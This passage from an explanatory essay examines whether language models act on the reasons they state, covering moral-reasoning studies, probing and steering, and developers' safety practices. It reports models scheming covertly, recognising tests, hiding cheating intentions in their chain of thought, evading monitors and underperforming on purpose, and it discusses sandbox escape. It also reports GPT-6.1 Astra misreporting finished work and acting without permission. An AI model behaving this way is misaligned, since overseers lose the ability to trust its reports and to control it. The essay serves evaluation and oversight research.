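| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than people on any task. On the new cases, three models did worse at noticing the relevant facts, and two of these also did worse at weighing them. None differed significantly from people in explaining why the facts mattered or in reaching a conclusion. The models therefore seem weakest at working out what matters, and a reader can easily miss such omissions in a well-argued answer.

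The reversal is modest and based on only 12 cases. The new cases also differed from the old ones in more than irrelevant details, and GPT-4o rewrote them, which may have affected its own results. The human answers were better than typical because the researchers chose the best of several for each case. Raters did not prefer the philosophers' answers either, perhaps because philosophers are no better at this or because the raters could not tell the difference. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would score.

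Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NORA*, removed the written case altogether. They showed 12 models short first-person videos, in one of which someone is mowing a lawn, and had them propose what to do next. Each proposal had to come with the visible facts and the reasons that supported it. People annotated 190 clips for comparison, and a language model annotated another 1,230. The score combines three parts, for the actions (*A*), the facts (*F*) and the support given for each action (*S*):

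score = (*A* × *F* × *S*)^(1/3)

To check that the score responds to bad reasons, the team replaced the reasons in the human annotations with wrong ones and kept the actions and facts. The score fell only to 0.83. With generic reasons, the support part was 0.524, but the total was still 0.804. Anyone assessing the reasons should therefore look at the support part separately. The models also did poorly on this part. They often found plausible actions and relevant facts but failed to connect each action to the right facts.

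Two people independently annotated the same 20 clips, and their agreement was 0.91 on the reasons but 0.61 on which action to choose. People can evidently agree on the reasons and still decide differently, which supports the case against scoring models by their verdicts alone.

### Do models reason or imitate reasoning?

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, suspect that models have learned only to sound morally mature. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. People reason from punishment and self-interest at stages 1 and 2, from rules and what others expect at stages 3 and 4, and from abstract principles such as universal rights at stages 5 and 6.

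The researchers gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. In one, Heinz must decide whether to save his wife by stealing a drug he cannot afford. Other language models assigned each of the more than 600 answers to a stage.

| Kohlberg stage | Models' answers | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4% | 30% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 and 6 | 86% | 20% |

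The models' average stages ranged only from 5.00 to 6.00, and even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. Telling a model to reason step by step or answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They think training with human feedback rewards the language of rights and dignity whether or not the model has learned the principles.

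The most important finding is that some models combined a justification from stage 5 or 6 with a choice more typical of stage 3 or 4. The gap was widest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. If a model's choice contradicts its stated reason, that reason probably did not produce the choice. However, Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, not by their choices. Someone might refuse to steal the drug because he fears prison or because he believes that everyone has a right to their property, so it is unclear how a choice by itself can belong to stage 4.

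Kasat and colleagues also call the models' answers to different dilemmas "logically indistinguishable", because the stages assigned to them hardly varied. But a person who always reasons from rights would be assigned the same stage every time, even if she applied those rights carefully to each case. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge a circularity, since Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers train models to say, and the models that judged the answers had the same kind of training. They have not yet checked the judges' classifications against human ones.

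Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic. They reanalysed MoReBench, a set of 1,000 dilemmas for which philosophers had written scoring criteria. Even strong models had satisfied only about 60% to 75% of these criteria. Zhu and Lazar thought the comparison was unfair, because the philosophers had listed considerations while the models had written open-ended answers. So they had models write criteria too. The table shows scores against the philosophers' criteria on a sample of 100 dilemmas.

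| Model | Open-ended answer | List of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

They also found that 44% of the philosophers' 11,450 criteria for the public dilemmas broke MoReBench's rule against tying a criterion to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

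The lists are convincing evidence that models can identify more considerations than they mention in a single answer, but weaker evidence that they weigh those considerations well, since listing is easier than weighing. The new criteria are also easier to satisfy because they are more general. Under them, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Either the small model reasons almost as well as the large one, or the test no longer distinguishes good reasoning from adequate reasoning.

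Both papers found that small models did nearly as well as large ones. Kasat and colleagues take this as evidence of a learned style, because they expect real moral reasoning to improve markedly with scale. Zhu and Lazar instead take it as evidence that even small models have the relevant moral knowledge. Both interpretations could be right, because a model can know many moral considerations and still mention them for reasons that have little to do with its verdict.

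Zhu and Lazar say that their results do not settle whether models judge for the right sort of reasons. They also limit their claim to structured dilemmas, which makes it compatible with the results on noticing relevant facts, from a study that Lazar co-authored. The contrary evidence they cite includes a finding by Shaw and colleagues (2026) that incidental emotional context can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. Kasat and colleagues propose a more direct test of the dispute. They would write pairs of dilemmas in which the most high-minded language goes with the wrong action, and see whether the model follows the language or chooses the right action.

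### Reasons given before and after a decision

Reasoning that a model writes before its verdict can influence that verdict. An explanation written afterwards can't, though it may still accurately describe how the model reached the verdict. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway and colleagues (2025) compared the two using more than 600 trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill someone whichever track it takes. They classified each rationale as consequentialist if it appealed to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, and as deontological if it appealed to duties or rights.

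Models tended to write deontological reasoning before deciding, but shifted towards consequentialism when explaining their decisions afterwards. If a duty appears in the reasoning and the number of lives saved appears in the explanation, at least one of the two accounts is incomplete. The comparison does not show which is more faithful. The duty may have been a standard opening with no effect on the decision, in which case the later explanation could be the more faithful one. Deleting the duty from the written reasoning, as in the tests of chains of thought, would help to settle this.

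In their rationales, models also appealed more to duties in balanced scenarios and more to outcomes in imbalanced ones. This could be sensible, because counting lives cannot settle a choice between equal numbers. It could also mean that a model picks whichever theory best fits a verdict it would have given anyway.

A model's stated confidence can be equally hard to interpret. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) lists a small model's answers to differently worded trolley problems. The model rated its confidence 8 or 9 when it chose to divert the trolley. It also gave 8 in several cases where it made no clear choice, including one where it wrote that there was no one "right" answer.

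### Training models to reason in a chosen framework

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, tried to teach a model an ethical framework and not just a set of verdicts. They used 680 scenarios in which people disagree about what to do. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each scenario as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and An and Du treated its decisions as the correct answers. In one scenario, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian answer was to kill the soldier, and the other two were to spare him.

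An and Du then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B for each framework, using reinforcement learning on 119 scenarios on which the frameworks disagreed. The reward had two parts:

- **The decision** earned 3 points if it matched the framework, and cost 1 point if it didn't or 3 points if it was unclear.
- **The reasoning** earned 0.3 points for each word it contained from a list associated with the framework, up to 2 points.

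They tested each copy on 50 other scenarios, using prompts that mentioned no framework. The table gives each copy's alignment score for the framework it was learning.

| Framework | Before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

Two of the three copies clearly applied what they had learned to new scenarios. However, the scores compare the three frameworks using a formula that can magnify small differences, and they always add up to 1. They are not percentages of correct decisions. An and Du also report each copy's best score on the test scenarios at any point in training, which makes the method look better. The deontological copy got worse after about half the training.

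The reward for reasoning depends only on vocabulary. A right decision earns 3 points without the right words and 5 with them, whether or not the reasoning led to the decision. A model could settle on sparing the soldier and then add "duty" and "obligation" to its explanation. An and Du point out that a model can't succeed by vocabulary alone, because a wrong decision with plenty of the right words earns only 1 point. They report no training run without the keyword reward, so it is unclear whether rewarding the words helped. Their results show that a pattern of choices can carry over to similar scenarios, but not that the reasoning carried over too.

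Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, trained small models to reproduce moral reasoning from large ones, and report that this transferred the large models' moral competence. They also tested 12 open models on four datasets and found that prompts with an explicit moral structure consistently improved accuracy. Kasat and colleagues found that changing the prompt had little effect, but they measured the stage of the reasoning rather than the accuracy of the verdict. If the large models' explanations were rationalisations, training on them teaches the small models to produce rationalisations too.

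### Probing and steering

The studies so far evaluate what models write. To study what happens inside a model, researchers often begin with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the model's activations. They run the model on many labelled examples, record the activations at one layer, and look for a weighted sum of them that separates the labels. If this sum also separates new examples, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use that information. For example, the activations probably also reveal a question's length, which need not affect the model's moral verdict.

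Steering tests whether there is an effect. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and researchers push the activations along it while the model is running:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* stands for the original activations, *v* is a direction of length 1 and α is the strength of the push. If the verdict changes, activations along this direction can influence it.

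In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) used both methods to study how models respond to two framings of a moral question. One asks whether an action is acceptable given a stated rule, and the other asks whether it is acceptable given its effects on the people involved. Shi looked for one direction that separated the two framings and another that separated acceptable from unacceptable actions. The table shows how closely the framing direction correlated with each property.

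| Model | Layer | Correlation with framing | Correlation with acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 of 28 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 of 32 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 of 32 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The other direction had a correlation of between 0.86 and 0.91 with acceptability and was almost unrelated to framing. The models therefore represented acceptability and framing separately, and did not simply treat questions about rules as stricter.

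The framing direction may only reflect wording, because the training questions used fixed phrases such as "considering the outcomes". Shi wrote 32 new questions without these phrases, and the probe classified 19 correctly. Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in five. A simple keyword search classified 24 correctly. Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to the style of moral reasoning in a question, not that they have internalised rule-based or consequence-based ethics.

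The steering results are stronger. Shi pushed Qwen's activations at layer 10 in one direction for questions about rules and in the opposite direction for questions about consequences, then measured how this changed the odds of Qwen answering "acceptable" rather than "unacceptable". Cohen's *d* is the average change divided by its standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect.

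| Framing | Correct answer | Odds of "acceptable" multiplied by | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | acceptable | 7.6 | 1.03 |
| Rule | unacceptable | 17.8 | 1.66 |
| Consequences | acceptable | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| Consequences | unacceptable | 0.25 | −1.14 |

As a control, Shi also pushed along two random directions, at a somewhat lower strength, and found less than half the effect of pushing along the framing direction. So the framing direction matters, although a fair part of the effect might come from disturbing the network in any direction. Pushing at any layer from 6 to 15 also worked, so it is unlikely that the result depended on choosing layer 10.

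It is less clear what the direction represents. A positive push made "acceptable" more likely for both framings, as it would if the direction represented general approval. Shi argues against this explanation using ten pairs of questions in which the two framings had opposite correct answers. The push corrected three of the ten answers about rules and changed none of the ten about consequences. But Shi also suggests that the model was already too confident in its answers about consequences for a push to change them. That would explain the difference even if the direction represented general approval, so ten pairs are not enough to rule this out.

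### From influence to reason

Changing a model's activations can give evidence about what causes its verdicts that correlations alone cannot. Suppose a probe finds activations that are high whenever patients are in danger, and the model recommends reporting a colleague in exactly those cases. The danger might explain the verdicts, but so might the word "hospital" if it appears in the same cases. If researchers change only the activations for danger and the verdict changes, the word "hospital" doesn't explain that change.

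Even so, a representation that can change a verdict need not be the reason for it in ordinary operation. A person can move a car by pushing it, but this doesn't show that anyone was pushing it when it drove past. Shi provides three grounds for caution about the framing direction:

- When Shi removed the direction from the activations, there was hardly any selective effect. The model may have other copies of the same information, or it may normally not rely on this direction.
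- On neutral questions, the direction did not predict which style of reasoning the model used of its own accord. The correlation was −0.06.
- The push may have put the network into an unusual state. At full strength, 94.2% of the activations stayed within three standard deviations of their normal average. For a bell curve, the figure would be 99.7%.

Researchers can keep the model closer to its ordinary operation by inserting activations from a real case, as in the test with the divers' alarm, instead of pushing its activations artificially. For the nurse's question, they could insert the activations for danger from a case where the drunk colleague works in an archive with no patients. If the model then stops recommending a report, its recommendation depended on the danger. They would also need to insert activations from cases that differ in other ways, such as the colleague's age, to check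 that the verdict does not change just as easily. Even a clear result could fit several accounts of the model's reasoning, as the alarm result did.

Researchers can also remove activations to test whether a model needs them. Kasat and colleagues cite Schacht and Lanquillon (2025), who used this method to identify groups of neurons specialised for different moral foundations, which are broad concerns such as care and fairness. Removing activations shows more about what a model relies on than pushing them does. But if a group of neurons handles fairness in general, removing it will not show whether fairness decided a particular case.

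### Thoughts that a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) connects the two designs by looking inside a model for the concepts it can state. The paper uses a tool called the Jacobian lens to identify concepts that the model's activations are "poised to verbalize". The tool measures the average effect of activations on the model's later output across many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place it within a band of the model's intermediate layers.

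The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most of it stays automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a person who can describe where she plans to shop, but not the activity that adjusts her posture. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have something that functions similarly, and Bownds reports that the J-space has all five of the properties they tested for. One can accept this without believing that the model is conscious.

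This could help check a model's stated reasons. If the model tells the nurse that patients could get hurt, researchers could see whether the concept of danger was in the J-space before the verdict. If it was absent, the model would seem to have come up with the explanation afterward. Even if it was present, danger might not be the reason, because the model might have been preparing to mention it whatever its verdict. The lens also measures average effects across many contexts, which may differ from the effect in this one.

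The finding also suggests that a model's stated reasons could be incomplete even if its training never rewarded it for hiding anything. If most of the model's processing stays outside the J-space, it may be unable to put into words some of the considerations behind a verdict.

The two designs have different weaknesses. Researchers can judge the stated reasons of any model they can talk to, on problems as complicated as the nurse's, but they learn little about what caused the verdict. Shi's interventions give evidence about causes, but only for small models with public weights, yes-or-no verdicts and a coarse distinction between two ways of asking. Researchers could combine the designs by having a model explain its verdict on a realistic case, finding the activations that represent the reason it gave, and replacing them with activations from a case where that reason does not apply. If the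 verdict stayed the same across many cases, while the same replacements changed what the model wrote, they would have good evidence that the reasons it gave did not cause its verdicts.

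## What developers of deployed models claim and show

The companies that build large language models could run such experiments on them, since they have the weights and training records. Anthropic and OpenAI also deliberately teach many of the reasons by training their models on written explanations of how to behave. Neither company claims to have proved which reasons its models act on.

### Two ways of teaching reasons

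Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests without teaching it any reason. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes a method the company had used since the launch of GPT-4. The method scores refusals by checking simple statements about the text, for example that it contains a brief apology and states an inability to comply. A model can pass these checks whatever led it to refuse.

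In the constitution for its Claude models, which it rewrote in January 2026, Anthropic explains at length why it wants each kind of behaviour, because it expects narrow rules to generalise badly. If it trained Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this did not help the person, Claude might learn that it should protect itself rather than look after the person.

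The constitution still contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude is supposed to keep to them even when it can't answer an argument for breaking them. Anthropic also wants Claude to stay honest and accept human oversight even if it stops being persuaded by the reasons for doing so. This is a sensible precaution against bad reasoning, but it means Anthropic doesn't want the behaviour to depend only on the reasons it has explained.

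Anthropic hopes that Claude will hold the values in Claude's constitution as its own, but acknowledges that training is imperfect and that a model could end up with harmful values. It also does not treat Claude's agreement with the constitution as strong evidence that the constitution is right, because training on the document helped produce that agreement. Training could likewise teach a model to recite the constitution's explanations without acting on them.

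OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, dates from December 2024. It teaches a model to reason from a written specification in four steps.

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant part of the specification, and reasons about the specification before it answers.
2. A second model, which also has the specification, scores the reasoning and the answer. Developers keep the good examples.
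3. They train the model on these examples with the specification removed from the prompt, so that it has to recall the policy by itself.
4. In reinforcement learning, a grader with access to the specification scores the answers, but it does not see the chain of thought.

OpenAI writes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that reasoning allows its models to follow the guidelines and policies the company has set. This is a fairly modest claim, because a model can follow policies without caring about what they protect.

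The two methods therefore suggest different intended reasons. Suppose someone asks for help breaking into a hospital's computers. A model that reasons from a specification may refuse because the policy forbids it, whereas Anthropic wants Claude to refuse because patients could get hurt. The difference would matter in a case the policy didn't cover. Developers could test for it by changing the policy so that it no longer forbids such help, while keeping the danger to patients the same. If the model then helped, it had been refusing because of the policy.

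### What developers measure before release

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tested whether deliberative alignment reduces scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports the rate of covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. After the models learned to reason about a specification against scheming, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

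These are large reductions, but rare and serious failures remained. OpenAI also warns that the models may have become better at recognising tests. If so, some of the good behaviour could have occurred because the models recognised a test, and that reason would no longer apply when people used them for real work.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Its researchers suppressed activations associated with recognising an artificial scenario, then repeated some of their tests. Misbehaviour rose in some cases, which suggests that the model's good conduct had partly depended on recognising the test. That is a bad reason for behaving well, and the result does not show that the model also had a good one.

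GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on most of the published safety tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of its task. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its programming agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as Sol.

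Fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or misbehaviour that is harder to detect. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and a monitor caught 80, while Astra misbehaved in 80 and the monitor caught 40. Astra would have half as many flags, although it misbehaved only a fifth less often. If the monitor relies partly on the chain of thought, it could miss more of Astra's misbehaviour, because OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought is less informative. Actions such as deleting a file are harder to hide, so some of the improvement is probably real.

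Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which alignment tests it had built after training. Such tests are better evidence of how a model generalises, because nobody could have trained the model on them.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built for long tasks, which a limited number of OpenAI staff used internally. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access until it had built new tests and added monitoring. A model that works for a long time has more opportunities to act on a bad reason, so tests with short tasks are weak evidence of stability.

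### A chain of thought that shows less

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can catch a stated intention to cheat. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability is less demanding than faithfulness, because a monitor only needs enough clues to detect bad behaviour.

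Astra does worse than Sol by this measure. OpenAI found it less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides secret messages in ordinary-looking text, and stresses that most of the worrying results come from tests in which testers told the model to evade monitors.

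Astra also has more control than Sol over what it writes while reasoning. Forkast, a news site, gives Astra's score for this as 60.9%, up from 16.1% for Sol. The score measures how well Astra can control its reasoning text, not how often it does so. More control could make the chain of thought less useful to a monitor, because a model could more easily leave out the reason it acted on if it had learned to.

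Astra's architecture may make future models harder to monitor. The model reportedly uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times and can therefore do more of its calculation before it outputs any text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because they expected other companies to take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

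OpenAI tries to keep the chain of thought informative by hiding it from automated graders. Suppose a model has to repair a program. An honest attempt earns 6 points on average, and cheating on the tests earns 10. A grader that reads the chain of thought deducts 8 points whenever the model admits to cheating. Cheating and admitting it now earns 2 points, less than an honest attempt, but cheating without admitting it still earns 10, so training will favour that.

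In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model penalised for thoughts about cheating learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Keeping the chain of thought from graders removes the direct incentive to hide, but it doesn't ensure that the model writes down its reasons. In the experiments with planted hints, reasoning models often omitted what had influenced them, although nobody had trained them to do so.

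Companies have also broken this rule by accident. OpenAI found that graders had seen the chain of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models, and the same thing happened in 8% of training episodes for Anthropic's Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI presented evidence that the exposure had not damaged monitorability.

The rule against grading the chain of thought also conflicts with teaching reasons. In deliberative alignment, developers select examples partly by how well the written reasoning applies the specification, then train the model to write such reasoning. If the model later writes that a policy forbids the request, this is weaker evidence about its reason, because it learned to write such sentences. The sentence may still influence the answer, as the sentence about boxed answers did in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment, but researchers would have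 to edit it to find out.

### A safety case for training

A safety case combines separate pieces of evidence into one argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used safety cases in industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

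OpenAI's guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argue that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

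The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The table restates each as a claim, with an assumption the claim depends on and evidence that OpenAI proposes, as described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

| Claim | Proposed evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not encourage misbehaviour | reviews of the training data by people and AI agents, and checks on whether the model recognises tests | reviewers can spot the flaws that the model could exploit |
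| The model cannot escape from its sandbox | attacks on the sandbox by versions of the model from the training run | these versions look as hard for a way out as the model in training might |
| Staff will stop harmful behaviour in time | a monitor designed to miss very little, and alerts that pause the run | the model's reasoning and actions reveal what it is doing |

None of these claims requires the model to have good reasons, and the second and third are meant to hold even if its reasons are bad. This helps while nobody can verify the reasons. OpenAI wrote in November that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains its frontier models without live internet access.

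The guidelines also include checks on the argument itself. The Chinese journalist 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that another member of the team must write a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. After a serious incident, researchers would experiment on the training process, for example by removing some of its inputs, which could show what in training led to the misbehaviour. That cause need not be the model's operative reason, just as the robot's past points explain why it now rescues swimmers but need not be its reason for rescuing them.

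The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if the sandbox blocked it or the model gave up. Counting these attempts would be valuable to anyone interested in reasons, because a failed attempt to escape is as much evidence of a model's aims as a successful one.

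The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model. This is a serious gap, because a model in use has much more access to the outside world than one in a sandbox. OpenAI says that alignment and system-level controls become more important as models gain access. It requires a safety review before each stage, but the case for deployment will have to depend more on the model's behaviour and less on its confinement.

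### "This model refuses for the reason we taught"

A developer could try to write a safety case about a model's reasons. OpenAI might claim, for example, that GPT-6 Astra refuses to help break into a hospital's computers because patients could get hurt, and that it taught the model this reason. That claim has at least five parts.

| Part of the claim | Evidence available | Evidence still needed |
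|---|---|---|
| OpenAI taught this reason | its written policies | a record of which reasons the training examples and rewards actually favoured |
| Astra refuses when the reason applies and helps when it doesn't | tests with harmful and harmless requests | pairs of requests that differ only in whether anyone could get hurt |
| The danger to patients produces the refusal | the chain of thought, when it mentions the danger | experiments that change how Astra represents the danger and leave everything else alone |
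| Astra is not refusing because it expects a grader or monitor to object | counts of how often it writes about being graded or monitored | a way to detect such considerations when Astra does not write them down |
| The reason will still operate in new situations | tests with attackers that OpenAI did not use in training, and monitoring after release | a bound on failures in a defined range of situations, including long tasks |

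Some of the evidence is better than a count of refusals. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the user's intention. A model that only reacts to alarming words should do badly on these, and Astra improved on all of them. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to refuse harmless requests. These results help to rule out simpler reasons than the intended one, such as avoiding certain words, but a model could pass either by responding to danger or by predicting what OpenAI's graders will reject.

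The fourth part is the hardest to support. OpenAI measures what it calls verbalised metagaming, in which a model reasons in its chain of thought about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. It separately counts oversight gaming, in which the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the test. In September it revised the card to emphasise that it measures only metagaming stated in the chain of thought. If Astra's chain of thought becomes less informative, the count of verbalised metagaming could fall even if Astra takes its graders into account just as often.

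Outside assessors may supply some of the missing evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for it.
- Strong tests do not elicit it.
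- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims come closer to addressing a model's reasons than anything in the guidelines, but they concern only the absence of one bad reason. A model could satisfy all four and still refuse the hospital request only because it contains the word "exploit". Goodfire's work may be more useful, since its researchers will analyse what happens inside the models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests.

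OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the assessors "employee-like access". But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Conversations with staff matter for the first part of the claim because the written policies may not show what the people who designed the rewards intended.

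### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. According to thezvi, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model had got worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

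The tests worked without having to identify the model's reasons, and OpenAI acted on the results despite the downside. One clear lie about finished work refutes the claim that a model always reports its work honestly, whatever produced the lie. But testing can't prove the claim, even with a thousand honest reports, because the model may have had no reason to lie in those cases.

Developers may need to know why a model misbehaved before they can repair it. If GPT-6.1 Astra falsely reported that it had tested a program, it might have learned that reports of finished work earn high scores, or it might have lost track of what it had done. In the first case developers should change the rewards, and in the second they should improve its memory of its own actions. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. If OpenAI trains the next version on scenarios that closely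 resemble the failed tests, passing those tests will be weaker evidence than before, as Kutasov and colleagues found with Claude.

In its documents on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports test results and also rates the model "Critical" in cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The rating triggers stricter safeguards. It depends on what the model can do, not on its reasons for acting, so an equally capable model that refused every harmful request for the right reasons would still be rated "Critical".

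The comparison on 54,000 Codex tasks is a test result that applies to those tasks, that monitor and that version of the model. To make it a guarantee, OpenAI would have to specify which future tasks it covers, what it assumes about the monitor, and how likely a failure is under those assumptions. Even then, the guarantee would only cover flagged behaviour. A guarantee about reasons would need evidence for every part of the claim about the hospital.

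OpenAI has since proposed making evidence of this kind a condition for building more capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.
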